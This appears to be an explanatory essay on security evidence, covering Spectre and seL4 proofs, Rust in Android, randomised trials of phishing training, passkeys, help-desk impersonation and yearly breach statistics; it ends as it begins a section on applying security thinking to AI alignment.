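Every proof about software relies on a simplified description of the machine that will run it. In January 2018 researchers published Spectre, an attack that exploited a difference between such descriptions and most modern processors. Murray and van Oorschot illustrate it with a program that reads item i from a list only after checking that i is within the list's length. It is easy to prove that this program never reads past the end of the list.

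On a real processor, it can, because the check takes time and the processor guesses the result and carries on. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the work. But by then it may have fetched data from beyond the list, which leaves a trace in the *cache*, a small, fast memory for recently used data. An attacker can time later reads to see what is in the cache and infer the secret from that. Meltdown, an attack published at the same time, used a similar shortcut to let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory.

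In an attack called row-hammer, a program reads the same memory cells so often that electrical interference changes the contents of neighbouring cells. Formal models typically assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. Murray and van Oorschot point out that such attacks do not refute any proof, because the theorems are about the model, but the attacks can still expose a user's password.

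seL4's developers openly exclude leaks through timing from their proof of confidentiality. They are now trying to prove that the kernel can prevent them, but software alone may not be enough. Sison (2026) describes earlier tests on an x86 processor, the type in most PCs, and two Arm processors, the type in most phones. They had no instruction to clear many of the internal memories that can carry such traces, and some of those memories could not be switched off either. On these chips some leaks were impossible to close, however good the kernel.

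Still, a proof greatly reduces what a security specialist has to check. With seL4, the specialist can check a short list of assumptions, which attackers can also read, instead of several thousand lines of C.

### Memory-safe languages

Most companies cannot spend several person-years on a proof for a few thousand lines of code. Ruling out one common class of flaws in all of their code takes less work. In C and C++, a program can write past the end of the memory reserved for some data, or keep using memory it has already released. Attackers use these mistakes to read secrets or run their own instructions. A *memory-safe* language prevents these mistakes.

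Rust, one such language, does much of this before the program runs. Its compiler applies strict rules about which part of a program may use a piece of memory and when, and it rejects code that breaks them. Rice's theorem means that a compiler cannot recognise every safe program, so Rust's designers let it reject some harmless ones. Programmers can work around this by marking a passage as "unsafe", which allows operations that the compiler cannot check, but they must then ensure that the passage is safe themselves.

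The best figures come from Android, Google's phone operating system, whose developers have written more and more of their new code in Rust. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). In *Rust in Android*, Google's Vander Stoep (2025) reports that they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. He puts their density in Rust code at about a thousandth of that in Android's C and C++ code.

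Google's engineers chose which parts to write in Rust, so the comparison with C is not a controlled experiment. But that choice can't easily explain a thousandfold difference, and Rust's rules give a clear reason to expect a large one. Google also found that the Rust code was easier to work with. Changes in Rust took 25% less time to review, and engineers had to withdraw them only a quarter as often.

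The other 80% or more of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were of different kinds. The Rust compiler can't detect, for instance, that a program fails to check a user's permission before showing a file. Ruling out that flaw takes a specification of who may see what, and either a proof that the program meets it or a lot of testing.

### Commands from a deceived user

Even correct specifications, complete proofs and hardware that matched the model would not have stopped the caller in the invented help desk breach, because the reset tool was already working as intended. The HACMS researchers proved that their quadcopter would act on every well-formed message with valid credentials, because an operator needs to rely on that. If an attacker talked the operator into handing over the credentials, the same theorem would guarantee that the quadcopter acted on the attacker's well-formed messages.

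A better specification could not remove this problem entirely. A program can respond only to the input it receives, such as the command, the credentials and the time of day. An employee who resets a password for a real colleague may press the same keys as one who resets it for an impostor. If the program receives the same input, it must either block the reset for the real colleague or allow it for the impostor.

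A specification can limit the harm that an authorised user can cause. For example, it might require a second person to approve large payments, so that an attacker has to deceive two people. In the last phase of HACMS, the researchers gave the Little Bird a verified module that overrode other commands to keep the helicopter inside a set area. In a demonstration, a maintenance worker who had turned against his employer loaded malicious software on board, but it could not make the helicopter leave the area. Such limits also restrict honest users, because an operator with a good reason to leave the area could not do so either.

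## 2004 to 2026: training people against phishing, and redesigning the login

In 2004, more than 500 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, received an email from a Colonel Robert Melville about a problem with their grades. An instructor had invented the colonel as a test, and more than 80% of the cadets clicked on the link in the email. Many companies now test their staff in this way, usually with *embedded training*, in which an employee who clicks lands on a page that explains the mistake and how to recognise the next phishing email. Engineers have meanwhile redesigned the login so that even an employee who is fooled by a phishing email has no password or code worth stealing.

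The evidence on training is more reliable than the evidence on the new login, because several employers have assigned staff to training at random, but it shows little benefit. The evidence for the new login comes mostly from companies' own experience, but the new login reduces stolen logins so much more than training does that the weaker research method matters less.

### Field trials of training

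Early experiments with embedded training had encouraging results, but employees with work to do behave differently from volunteers in a laboratory. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports that most of the experiments took place in laboratories with volunteers, who in one case spent 15 minutes on the material.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a 15-month experiment at a company of more than 56,000 people. Each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees received eight simulated phishing emails. A random half of them saw a training page whenever they did something dangerous, such as typing a password into the false website, and the other half did not. The half with the training page did something dangerous 2,730 times, against 2,155 times in the other half, so the training appeared to increase dangerous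 actions by about a quarter. The page could only influence people who had already failed once, and repeated clicking was indeed more common in the group that had it, with 801 people clicking on two or more emails, against 647 in the other group.

Lain and colleagues suspect that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page agreed that it had made them feel safe. But only 151 of the 1,000 employees sent the questionnaire completed it, so this explanation is tentative. Employees could also close the page without reading it, so the trial measured the effect of offering training rather than of taking it.

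Ho and colleagues found a small benefit instead. Their trial covered 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, between January and October 2023. Each employee received one simulated email in each of eight months. Four random groups saw different versions of a training page after clicking, and a fifth group saw only an error message. On average over ten different emails, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. Chance is an unlikely explanation for this difference, but it was tiny next to the differences between emails:

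| Subject of the email | Clicked, without training | Clicked, four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Switching a phishing email's topic from a password warning to a new vacation policy helps an attacker far more than training helps the defender. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked on at least one phishing email.

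The practical effect of training depends on how many phishing emails arrive. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month, and that roughly 15,000 malicious ones could get past its filters. If each reached one employee and was as persuasive as the average test email, training would cut monthly clicks from about 2,060 to about 1,810.

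One reason for the small effect is that employees mostly skipped or abandoned the training. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who had completed an interactive version, with questions about an example email, later had 19% lower odds of clicking than those who had not. The exercise may have taught them something, or careful people may be more likely to finish it. Ho and colleagues lean slightly towards the first explanation, because people who finished a plain page of advice did no better than those who did not. But the interactive version took more effort to complete, so the people who finished it may have been more careful to begin with than those who finished the plain page.

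UC San Diego Health also requires all staff to take a security course every year. Employees who had taken it in the past month clicked on phishing links about as often as those who were overdue. This is evidence against a benefit that fades over the year, but the comparison could not detect a permanent benefit because everyone had to take the course.

A third trial, at an American financial technology firm, seems to have the most negative results. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) analysed 12,511 employees, each of whom received one simulated phishing email. About half had watched videos and taken a quiz, and almost all the others had also done interactive exercises. The trained employees clicked 10.5% of the time and the few untrained ones 9.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

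The title claims more than this result supports. For legal reasons, the firm needed nearly everyone to take the course, so the untrained group had only 462 people. With a group that small, the result is compatible with anything from a reduction of about 2 points to an increase of about 3.5, so it does not contradict the 1.7-point benefit at UC San Diego Health.

The firm's data also show that a smaller sample can mislead. *Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), a poster that apparently describes an earlier look at the same trial, reported that interactive training had increased reporting of suspicious emails by 37%. Its abstract gives a sample of about 4,000. In the full sample, the reporting rates were 9.9% with interactive training and 8.9% without any training, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

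The small benefit of training may come from the reminder rather than the lesson. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 4,554 employees that used three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. Employees who saw training material after a mistake did better on later emails than a control group, but those who received only a warning about the consequences of failing again did at least as well. Rewards for reporting did not help, nor did compulsory training for the employees who failed most. In interviews, even the most susceptible employees said they had learned nothing new or useful from the material; they knew what phishing was but had not been paying attention when the emails arrived.

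The newest large study, *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026), is an observational analysis of records of 19,341 university employees from 2016 to 2020. People who clicked on one simulated phishing email clicked on the next 20% of the time, against 9% for people who had not clicked. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjustment for these differences, clicking and seeing the training page still raised the chance of clicking next time by an estimated 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the records cannot separate the effect of the page from that of the click. This increase largely disappeared after pages that addressed the emotions a message exploited or explicitly urged people to report the message. Those designs would be good candidates for a randomised trial.

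### Why training companies report larger gains

KnowBe4, the training company where Kevin Mitnick worked, advertises much better results. Its 2025 benchmarking report gives a click rate of about 33% before training and about 4% after a year. The company compares staff at the same customers before and after training, without an untrained control group.

Figures from UC San Diego Health show how such a comparison can mislead. Its untrained employees clicked on 31.0% of the vacation emails and 1.6% of the password emails. A company that sent the vacation email first and the password email last would record a 95% drop in its click rate without training anybody. Rozema and Davis found the same pattern when they used a standard difficulty scale from NIST, the American standards institute. Employees clicked on 7% of easy emails and 15% of hard ones. So a security department that has promised its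 board a click rate of 2% can reach it by sending easier tests.

Other changes can produce a similar decline. Employees learn what their company's tests look like, and those who click most often may leave. Customers can drop out too, and a company that is still running tests after a year may care more about security than one that stopped. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) therefore recommends that studies publish how many people they assigned to each group, how many they analysed and what happened to the rest. KnowBe4's customers may still have benefited, but a before-and-after figure cannot separate any benefit from changes that would have happened anyway.

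### Warnings and reports from staff

In their first trial, Lain and colleagues had much better results with a one-line warning that an email looked suspicious. A random third of employees saw this warning above each simulated phishing email. They clicked 1,427 times, 64% less than the 3,964 clicks in the third without warnings. A longer warning that listed the reasons for suspicion did not do significantly better.

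The real benefit is probably smaller. The company put these warnings only on its simulated emails, not on genuine emails its filter was unsure about, so some employees may have worked out that a warning meant a test. In normal use, harmless messages would also carry warnings, which people might start to ignore. A warning also helps only when a filter has noticed something odd.

Employees also helped detect phishing. The same company added a button for reporting suspicious emails, and people kept using it throughout the 15 months. About 10% of the reports on simulated emails came within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if 100 employees received the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 would report it, very probably including at least one within five minutes. The security team could then delete the other copies. In the last five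 months of the trial, employees' reports identified 252 real phishing campaigns, totaling 28,830 emails. An automatic filter sorted the reports first, so the company's specialists had only about one and a half reports a day to handle.

Even so, someone may click before anyone reports the email. At the financial technology firm, 17 test emails were both reported and clicked, and the first report came before the first click for only 9 of them. In those cases the report typically came about half an hour earlier, so the response has to be quick and preferably automatic. This defence is also much weaker against an attacker who writes to a single employee, because nobody else can report the email.

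### A login that gives a false website nothing

Phishing training teaches employees to notice that firm-login.com is not firm.com. With a phishing-resistant login, the browser does this instead, and it compares the addresses exactly every time.

The method uses a pair of numbers, a private key and a public key. A device can use the private key to *sign* a piece of data. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly produce one without the private key. The device may be a small security key that plugs into a computer, or a phone or laptop, in which case the key pair is usually called a passkey. In simplified form, the login works like this:

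1. When an employee registers the device with firm.com, it creates a key pair for that address. It keeps the private key and sends the public key to the site.
2. At each later login, the site sends a *challenge*, c, a long random number that it has not used before.
3. The browser checks the address of the page on the screen and passes it to the device with the challenge. The page cannot substitute another company's address.
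4. The device looks for a private key that belongs to this address. If it has one, it waits for the employee to touch it or unlock it, and then computes the signature s = Sign(private key, (address, c)).
5. The site uses the public key to check that s is a valid signature on its own address and on the challenge that it has just sent.

Suppose an employee believes a phishing message and opens firm-login.com. The attacker starts a login at the real site, receives a challenge and passes it to the employee's browser. The browser reports the address firm-login.com to the device, which has no key for that address and so signs nothing. If the employee had registered the device with the false site, the device would sign with a different key and the signature would cover the wrong address. The real site would reject the signature for either reason. The attacker couldn't reuse a signature from an earlier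 login either, because it would cover an old challenge.

A six-digit code from a text message or an app lacks this protection. It shows that the employee has the phone, but it isn't tied to the site where the employee types it. An attacker who collects the code on a fake page can enter it on the real one before it expires. The employee can also read the code to an attacker over the phone, as Motorola's staff did for Mitnick.

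Password managers offer part of the same protection, because they fill in a password only at the address where the user saved it. A user can still copy the password and paste it into the false page. A security key gives the user nothing to copy, so even a fully deceived employee cannot hand over the login. Ho and colleagues suggest both tools as a better use of money than training, although they acknowledge that each can be awkward to use.

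Like the software proofs in the previous section, this guarantee has conditions. The attacker must not control the employee's computer or be able to extract the private key from the device. The site must also not offer a weaker way to log in, such as a password and a text message for people who have left their key at home.

### Google, Twilio and Cloudflare

Google began requiring security keys for all staff in early 2017. In July 2018 it told the journalist Brian Krebs that since then nobody had successfully phished the work account of any of its more than 85,000 employees. Google was reporting on itself and could count only attacks it had detected. But at the click rates in the field trials, thousands of its employees would have fallen for a phishing email in that time, so something other than their vigilance must have protected the accounts.

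Google also compared login methods among its ordinary users, in research published in 2019 with New York University and UC San Diego. Codes sent by text message stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks but only 76% of attacks aimed at particular people. Security keys stopped all attacks of both kinds. Users had chosen their own protection, and those who buy a security key are probably more careful than most, which may have inflated the result for keys. But skilled attackers are also most likely to target careful users, and the way security keys work gives good reason to expect them to stop nearly all phishing.

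In the summer of 2022, similar messages reached two technology companies with different logins, creating something closer to an experiment. On 20 July, at least 76 employees of Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, received text messages within about a minute, linking to a copy of the company's login page. Three employees typed in their passwords, which went straight to the attackers. The false page then asked for a one-time code, but Cloudflare's staff used security keys and had no codes to enter, so the attackers could not log in with the passwords.

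Employees of Twilio, which sends text messages and places calls for other businesses, received similar messages, supposedly from their IT department. Some entered their login details, which the attackers used to get into Twilio's internal systems. Twilio discovered this on 4 August and eventually found that the attackers had reached the data of 209 customers. It then issued security keys to all employees. The wider campaign compromised 9,931 accounts at more than 130 organisations, according to figures that Rozema and Davis cite.

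The two companies differed in more than their logins, and two cases are too few for a statistical comparison. The evidence from within Cloudflare is more convincing. About 4% of the employees known to have received the message gave up their passwords, but the attack still failed at the step where the key was supposed to stop it.

### Stolen sessions

Criminals who cannot imitate a login may still be able to get into an account after the employee has logged in. After a successful login, the site gives the browser a *session token*, a long secret number that the browser sends with every later request so that the employee does not have to log in again for each page. Anyone who copies the token can use the account until the token expires, because the site checks the key only at login.

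Attackers get tokens in two main ways. Some put a false site between the employee and the real one, let the employee log in through it and keep the token that comes back. A phishing-resistant login prevents this because it doesn't work through the wrong address. Others trick employees into running malicious software that copies tokens from the browser's files, which a security key doesn't stop.

One remedy is to protect the session with a key pair as well. Google has been adding such a feature to Chrome. The computer creates a private key that is hard to copy, and the site regularly requires a fresh signature before it extends the session. A thief who has copied only the token soon loses access. Malicious software that stays on the employee's computer could still act through the browser, so companies also need to detect it and limit what each account can reach.

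### The telephone and the help desk

Other attackers moved from email to phone calls. By 2025, calls had become a more common way to break in than phishing emails in the cases that Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) covers. An email filter has no message to inspect before a call, and there may be no link for the browser to check.

Verizon's 2026 report found that the median click rate in simulated attacks was 40% higher by voice and text than by email, though neither rate was above about 2%. The tests measure whether employees fall for the first approach, but not how they handle the long conversation with a skilled caller that follows. Most training has concentrated on email, and much of it teaches people to look for clumsy spelling, which language models no longer produce. Mandiant recommends training for live calls too, particularly for help desk staff.

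The help desk matters most because it can undo the protection of a good login. Employees lose phones and security keys, and the help desk has to let them back in. If an attacker persuades its staff to reset a password and register a new device, the system will accept the attacker's device as genuine, and every signature from it will be valid. An attacker can therefore avoid a strong login if the process for recovering lost access is easier to get through.

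An attack that began with impersonation led the British retailer Marks and Spencer to stop taking online orders for more than six weeks in 2025, and the company expected to lose about £300 million in operating profit. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that July that the attackers had got in on 17 April through "sophisticated impersonation". He said they had posed as a particular person, using that person's details, and that a third party had been involved. News reports said the attackers had talked an outsourced help desk into resetting a password, which Norman did not confirm. Attackers had reportedly used a similar call against the casino company MGM Resorts in 2023, at an estimated cost of $100 million.

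Neither sum measures the damage from the call alone, because the attackers still had to gain wider access once they were inside. A company can make that harder. Mandiant advises giving each account only the access its owner needs, and watching for unusual behaviour both during and after login.

Training help desk agents better is more promising than training everyone, since there are fewer of them and they deal with resets every day. But a caller who fails with one agent can call again and get another. If agents give in to one such call in twenty, an attacker who makes 14 calls has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

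A company can redesign its reset tool to require stronger evidence of identity, so that a reset does not depend on which agent answers. The tool might block a reset until the employee has approved it on a device that is already registered, or until a manager who knows the employee has confirmed it in person or on a video call. For administrators, it might require a second approval and a delay, with a notice to every address on file. Details such as a date of birth or a staff number are poor evidence of identity, because attackers can look them up or buy them before they call.

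All of these checks will sometimes lock out a real employee, such as one who is travelling with a new phone and has an urgent deadline. Giving everyone a second security key to keep at home or in the office means fewer locked-out employees call the help desk, so staff can take longer to verify those who do.

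## 2008 to 2026: what the yearly breach counts show

Verizon has published its breach report since 2008 and now draws its cases from investigators, police forces, insurers and many others. In every edition since 2021, people have played a part in well over half of the breaches. Since 2023, exploiting software flaws has grown from a minor way of breaking into systems to the most common one. How well these findings represent breaches in general depends on what the analysts count and which cases reach them.

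### The human element since 2021

| Edition | Breaches with a human element | Change in the count |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 85% | |
| 2022 | 82% | |
| 2023 | 74% | |
| 2024 | 68%, later corrected to 61% | Malicious insiders left out |
| 2025 | 60% | |
| 2026 | 62% | |

Part of this fall comes from changes in how Verizon counts. In 2024, Verizon removed malicious insiders from the human element, which it had presented as a measure of what security training might prevent. Under the old definition, according to Verizon's 2024 edition, the figure would have been 76%, slightly more than the year before. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) lowered the 2024 figure again, to 61%, because some extortion cases had been wrongly counted as social engineering. In those cases, the attackers had stolen the data by automated means and only then demanded money. Some of the decline is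 probably real, because Verizon also links a gentle fall since 2022 to the growing use of exploits.

The last three figures are almost identical, but the mix of breaches behind them changed. Breaches that consisted mainly of mistakes, such as sending a document to the wrong person, made up 25% of the total in the 2024 edition, 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026. The share peaked in 2024 partly because Verizon had begun to receive reports of many breaches that organisations were legally required to disclose.

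### Whether a stolen password is a human failure

Verizon describes a human-element breach as one in which a person was a "gating factor", meaning that somebody at the organisation had to click, answer the phone or otherwise take part for the attack to progress. Stolen passwords fit this description poorly, because although an employee may have typed the password into a fake website, criminals may also have taken it from another company's database without the employee's help.

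Without credential abuse, the human element in 2025 would fall from 60% of breaches to between 37% and 44%, by a rough calculation from the components that DomainTools reproduced. Errors rarely overlap with the rest, so they contribute their full 14 points. Social actions (23%) and interaction with malicious software (7%) add 23 points if they overlap completely and 30 if they never do. If these three components and credential abuse make up the whole category, the remaining 16 to 23 points are breaches that count as human only because somebody used a stolen password. Anyone who does not regard that as a human failure would conclude that people figured in less than half of breaches.

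Passwords stolen by malicious software are the hardest to classify. An *infostealer* is a program that copies saved passwords and login tokens from a computer. The attacker may have tricked an employee into installing it as a video player, or may have exploited a flaw in the browser, but the investigator of the later breach may see only a login with the right password. Mandiant's investigators put such cases in a separate category, stolen credentials, which also includes passwords from leaked databases and public code.

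How attackers obtained a password matters less for the claim that they could get in even if software were perfect, because the login system worked as intended when it accepted the correct password. Most of these breaches are better described as failures of a design that relies on secrets people can lose. A phishing-resistant login would leave no password to steal, so the breaches are not strong evidence that people will always be a weak point.

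Stolen passwords also appear in the history of many organisations that suffer *ransomware*, an attack in which criminals lock up or steal data and demand payment. In Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the full version of that year's report, 73% of the ransomware victims studied had a known leak of credentials during the year. For half of those, a leak had occurred in the 95 days before the criminals named the victim. That sounds like cause and effect, but leaks are very common. The small organisations in the data had a median of seven a year. If seven leaks occur at random times, the probability that at least one falls in a given 95-day period is

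1 − (1 − 95/365)^7 ≈ 88%.

The timing alone is therefore little evidence that the leaks led to the attacks.

### Exploits become the largest single way in

The initial access vectors have changed much more than the human element. Verizon's figures exclude breaches by error and misuse, and for 2026 they cover 19,905 cases:

| Edition | Exploits | Credential abuse | Phishing | Pretexting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
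| 2024 | about 15% | 31% | about 15% | not listed |
| 2025 | 20% | 22% | 16% | not listed |
| 2026 | 31% | 13% | 16% | 6% |

Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), a news report, calls this the first time in the DBIR's 19-year history that stolen credentials have not ranked first. But Verizon's analysts write that they have tracked initial access vectors for only "a few years", so the record for this comparison is shorter than 19 years.

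Since 2025 the analysts have assigned each breach to only one initial vector, so the shares can be added. In 2026 phishing, credential abuse and pretexting came to 35%, compared with 31% for exploits, so attackers still began with a person or a password slightly more often than with a software flaw. The gap was much larger in 2025, at 38% to 20%.

The new pretexting category accounts for a little of the difference. Without it, credential abuse would have been 16%, and if the phishing figure had stayed the same, the two together would have been 32%. So an 18-point lead shrank to between one and four points, depending on the categories used.

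Even the order is uncertain, because 34% of the breaches fall under none of the four headings. Verizon's wider count of attackers' actions has a large "Other" category for hacking and malicious software that analysts know was present but could not classify. If exploits were slightly more common among such cases than people and passwords combined, they could also come out ahead in the total.

The sample also changed. The 2026 edition covers almost twice as many breaches as the one before, partly because Verizon's analysts collected more cases in bulk from public extortion campaigns, espionage campaigns and ransomware groups. A year earlier, they had used only a sample of their ransomware data so that it wouldn't overwhelm the rest. Verizon gives a margin of error of at most 0.9 percentage points for its breach figures, but this covers only random variation, not changes in how the cases were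 collected.

One flaw in a popular product can lead to a great many breaches, whereas an attacker who phones help desks has to persuade each company separately. In the 2024 edition, the share of breaches that began with an exploit rose by 180%, largely because criminals had used a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit against its customers. That share therefore depends a lot on whether a flaw like MOVEit's turned up that year.

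Phishing's share of breaches stayed at 16% from 2025 to 2026, but the number of recorded phishing breaches rose from about 1,600 to 3,200 because the sample was larger. The number of recorded breaches that began with exploits roughly tripled, from about 2,000 to 6,200. Better data collection could account for much of both increases.

The balance between people and software also varies by industry. The figures below come from Verizon's summary of the 2026 report, which does not give pretexting separately for each industry:

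| Industry | Exploits | Phishing and credential abuse | Human element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 22% | 35% | 65% |
| Healthcare | 20% | 25% | 54% |
| Education | 34% | 30% | 68% |
| Manufacturing | 38% | 24% | 56% |
| Public administration | 40% | 28% | 69% |
| Retail | 42% | 23% | 58% |

Phishing and stolen passwords together still account for a much larger share of breaches than exploits in finance and healthcare, but a much smaller share in retail. Public administration has the highest share of breaches involving the human element, partly because government offices send so much mail and some of it goes to the wrong people. It also has nearly the highest share of exploits. Verizon cautions that reporting rules and sample sizes differ between industries, so the table doesn't reliably show which industry has the most careful staff.

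How attackers get in also depends on who they are. In the 2025 edition, as many as 70% of breaches motivated by espionage began with an exploit. Most of these attackers work for governments or with their support, so the figure is hard to reconcile with Bruce Schneier's line that amateurs attack machines and professionals target people. His line better fits the criminal groups that specialise in calling help desks.

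Attackers who break in through a software flaw often don't need another one later. *Privilege escalation* means gaining wider powers once inside, for example by taking over an administrator's account. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that 83% of privilege escalation cases did not involve exploiting a software flaw. Attackers relied on stolen credentials, careless settings and accounts with more access than their owners needed. Flawless software would have prevented many of the initial break-ins Verizon counted, but few of the privilege escalations.

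### Other counts and who reports to them

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigates breaches for its clients. Its report *M-Trends 2026* lists exploits as the most common first step for the sixth year in a row, at 32% of the 2025 cases in which investigators could identify the first step. Next were voice phishing at 11%, another group's earlier break-in at 10%, stolen credentials at 9% and email phishing at 6%, down from 22% in 2022. Voice phishing, email phishing and stolen credentials add up to 26%, so exploits lead in Mandiant's data even when these three are combined.

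This probably understates the role of deception. Some criminals specialise in getting into organisations and then hand their access to others. According to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), these specialists use malicious advertisements and ClickFix, a trick in which a web page persuades visitors to run a command to fix an invented problem. When the second group attacks, Mandiant records a prior compromise, even if the specialists got in by deceiving an employee. Prior compromise was the most common first step in ransomware cases, at 30%.

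Mandiant also attributes 6% of cases to insiders. Most of these were North Korean IT workers who got jobs under false or stolen identities, so they deceived someone in recruitment before they had any access. If every prior compromise and every insider case had begun with deception, the people-and-password total would be 42% instead of 26%. The true figure is presumably between the two.

In Mandiant's cloud cases the order was reversed, with voice phishing first at 23% and exploits at only 6%. A likely reason is that a company that rents its software from a cloud provider has fewer servers of its own to attack, while its employees' accounts can be logged into from anywhere. In one campaign in the first half of 2025, attackers phoned employees and persuaded them to approve a modified version of a legitimate application, which gave the attackers access to company data without exploiting a flaw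 in the cloud service.

Counts by other organisations disagree even more. For the year to June 2025, ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, attributed about 60% of intrusions to phishing, defined broadly to include phone calls and malicious advertisements, and about 21% to exploits. Cisco Talos, which also investigates breaches for clients, reported phishing in half of its cases in the first quarter of 2025. In the third quarter, after attackers had begun exploiting new flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint, it found exploits of internet-facing applications in more than 60% of cases. The insurer Coalition attributed 60% of its 2024 claims to hijacked business email accounts and fraudulent money transfers.

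These organisations hear from different victims. A company is more likely to pay for outside investigators when an attacker is deep inside its network than when an employee has paid a false invoice. Technology and finance companies together made up almost a third of Mandiant's cases. An insurer hears about the false invoice because the customer wants the money back, but it may never learn of a spy who copied files. Some insurance claims don't meet Verizon's definition of a breach, because the criminal took money but no data. Talos's quarterly figures rest on relatively few cases, so a single widely exploited flaw can reverse the ranking within months.

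No single figure can therefore show how attackers most often get into organisations in general. A safer conclusion is that exploits are the most common method in serious network intrusions, and deception is the most common in cloud account breaches and payment fraud.

### Why exploits rose

The American cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. According to Verizon, organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the catalogued flaws found on their systems in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. They had repaired another 58% on some machines but not others, and had not repaired the remaining 16% at all. The data come from more than 13,000 organisations.

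The median time to a full repair was 43 days. Verizon's analysts compare this with 32 days the year before, but the comparison looks faulty. In the 2025 edition, 32 days was the figure for *edge devices*, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, which stand between an organisation's network and the internet. The figure for the whole catalogue was 38 days. Unless the analysts later recalculated that figure, repairs took about five days longer, not eleven.

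Help Net Security blames the rise in exploits on slow patching, but organisations also had more to repair. A typical one had 16 catalogued flaws on its systems in 2025, up from 11. A separate set of scans covered 527 million instances of such flaws. After 28 days, 35% were still open, compared with 27% the year before, even though organisations had repaired almost 60% more instances in that time (about 343 million, against about 216 million in 2024).

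Slower patching cannot explain the whole rise. Verizon reports that patching speeds in 2025 had only fallen back to their 2023 level, when the share of breaches that began with an exploit was about half as large. The larger number of flaws probably explains some of the difference, and Verizon's bulk collection of cases may too.

The benefit of faster patching depends on the flaw. Of the catalogued flaws that Verizon's partners could monitor, attackers used almost half on nearly every day of the year, and about 80% of these had been public since before 2024. An organisation that installed patches within a month or two would have been safe from those older flaws. But no organisation can patch a zero-day before attackers start using it. Kutscher gives an average time to exploitation of minus seven days, meaning that attackers started, on average, a week before the patch came out. A few zero-days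 that attackers used in secret for months can pull the average below zero, so attackers may not have been first in most cases.

Better code would help with both kinds. Verizon found that 89% of organisations had to repair memory-safety flaws, which languages such as Rust largely prevent. If all such flaws disappeared, some attackers would switch to stolen passwords or phone calls, so breaches would fall by less than exploits would.

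Neither set of counts covers 2026, when AI systems began to find software flaws in large numbers. Verizon's newest cases date from October 2025 and Mandiant's from December 2025. Verizon's analysts acknowledge that it is a challenge for an annual report to keep up with such fast advances. Their next edition is due in 2027.

### Where "90%" and "95%" come from

Recent breach counts contain no figure close to the 95% of breaches that training companies and conference speakers often blame on human error, or to the more than 90% of attacks they say begin with an email. Both figures began as narrower claims.

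The best-known source for the 95% figure is IBM's *Cyber Security Intelligence Index* of 2014. IBM reported that human error was a contributing factor in over 95% of the incidents its staff investigated. Its examples of error included clicking on a malicious attachment, misconfigured systems, poor patch management, default passwords and lost laptops. This is a much weaker claim than saying that human error causes 95% of all breaches. By 2022, however, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* stated that 95% of cybersecurity issues could be traced to human error.

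The figure for email goes back at least to 2012, when the security company Trend Micro reported that 91% of *targeted* attacks involved spear-phishing, which is phishing aimed at a particular person or organisation. Targeted attacks were rare and unlike most others. Later versions often dropped the word "targeted", so a finding about the method spies preferred became a claim about attacks in general. An older figure of 90%, which Whitten and Tygar took from a 1996 talk, was the share of failures blamed on configuration errors.

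A broad enough definition of human error easily produces such numbers. In the 2026 data, the human element was present in 62% of breaches and exploits in 32%. Suppose that every exploit also counts as human error, because somebody failed to install a patch or wrote the faulty code. The total would be 94% if the two groups did not overlap. They do overlap, so it would be lower, but counting a few more kinds of mistake could make up the difference. Verizon's analysts concede that all breaches involve humans "to some degree", so they try to separate breaches in which a person had to take part from those that ran automatically.

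A figure of 95% also doesn't help a security department decide what to do, because it groups the help desk agent who reads out a password with the manager who postpones a patch and the programmer who wrote the flaw. Training people to recognise suspicious calls might help the agent, but it would do nothing about the manager or the programmer.

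## 2017 to 2024: the security lesson is applied to AI risk

Some researchers who worry about advanced AI regard computer security as the best guide they have. They argue that in both fields a system can behave well in ordinary use and still fail when something capable searches for its flaws. Their main concern is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that could match people at almost any intellectual task. *Alignment* is the work of making such a system pursue what people want. Critics reply that a trained AI model has too little in common with the software that attackers target for the comparison to be useful. Both sides have written far more about flaws in machines than about people who can be deceived.

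### Security mindset

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the argument in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by MIRI. He took the phrase "security mindset" from Bruce Schneier, who meant the habit of noticing how things could be made to fail. For example, when Schneier learned that the maker of a toy ant farm mails the ants separately, he remarked that the company would send live ants to anyone he named.

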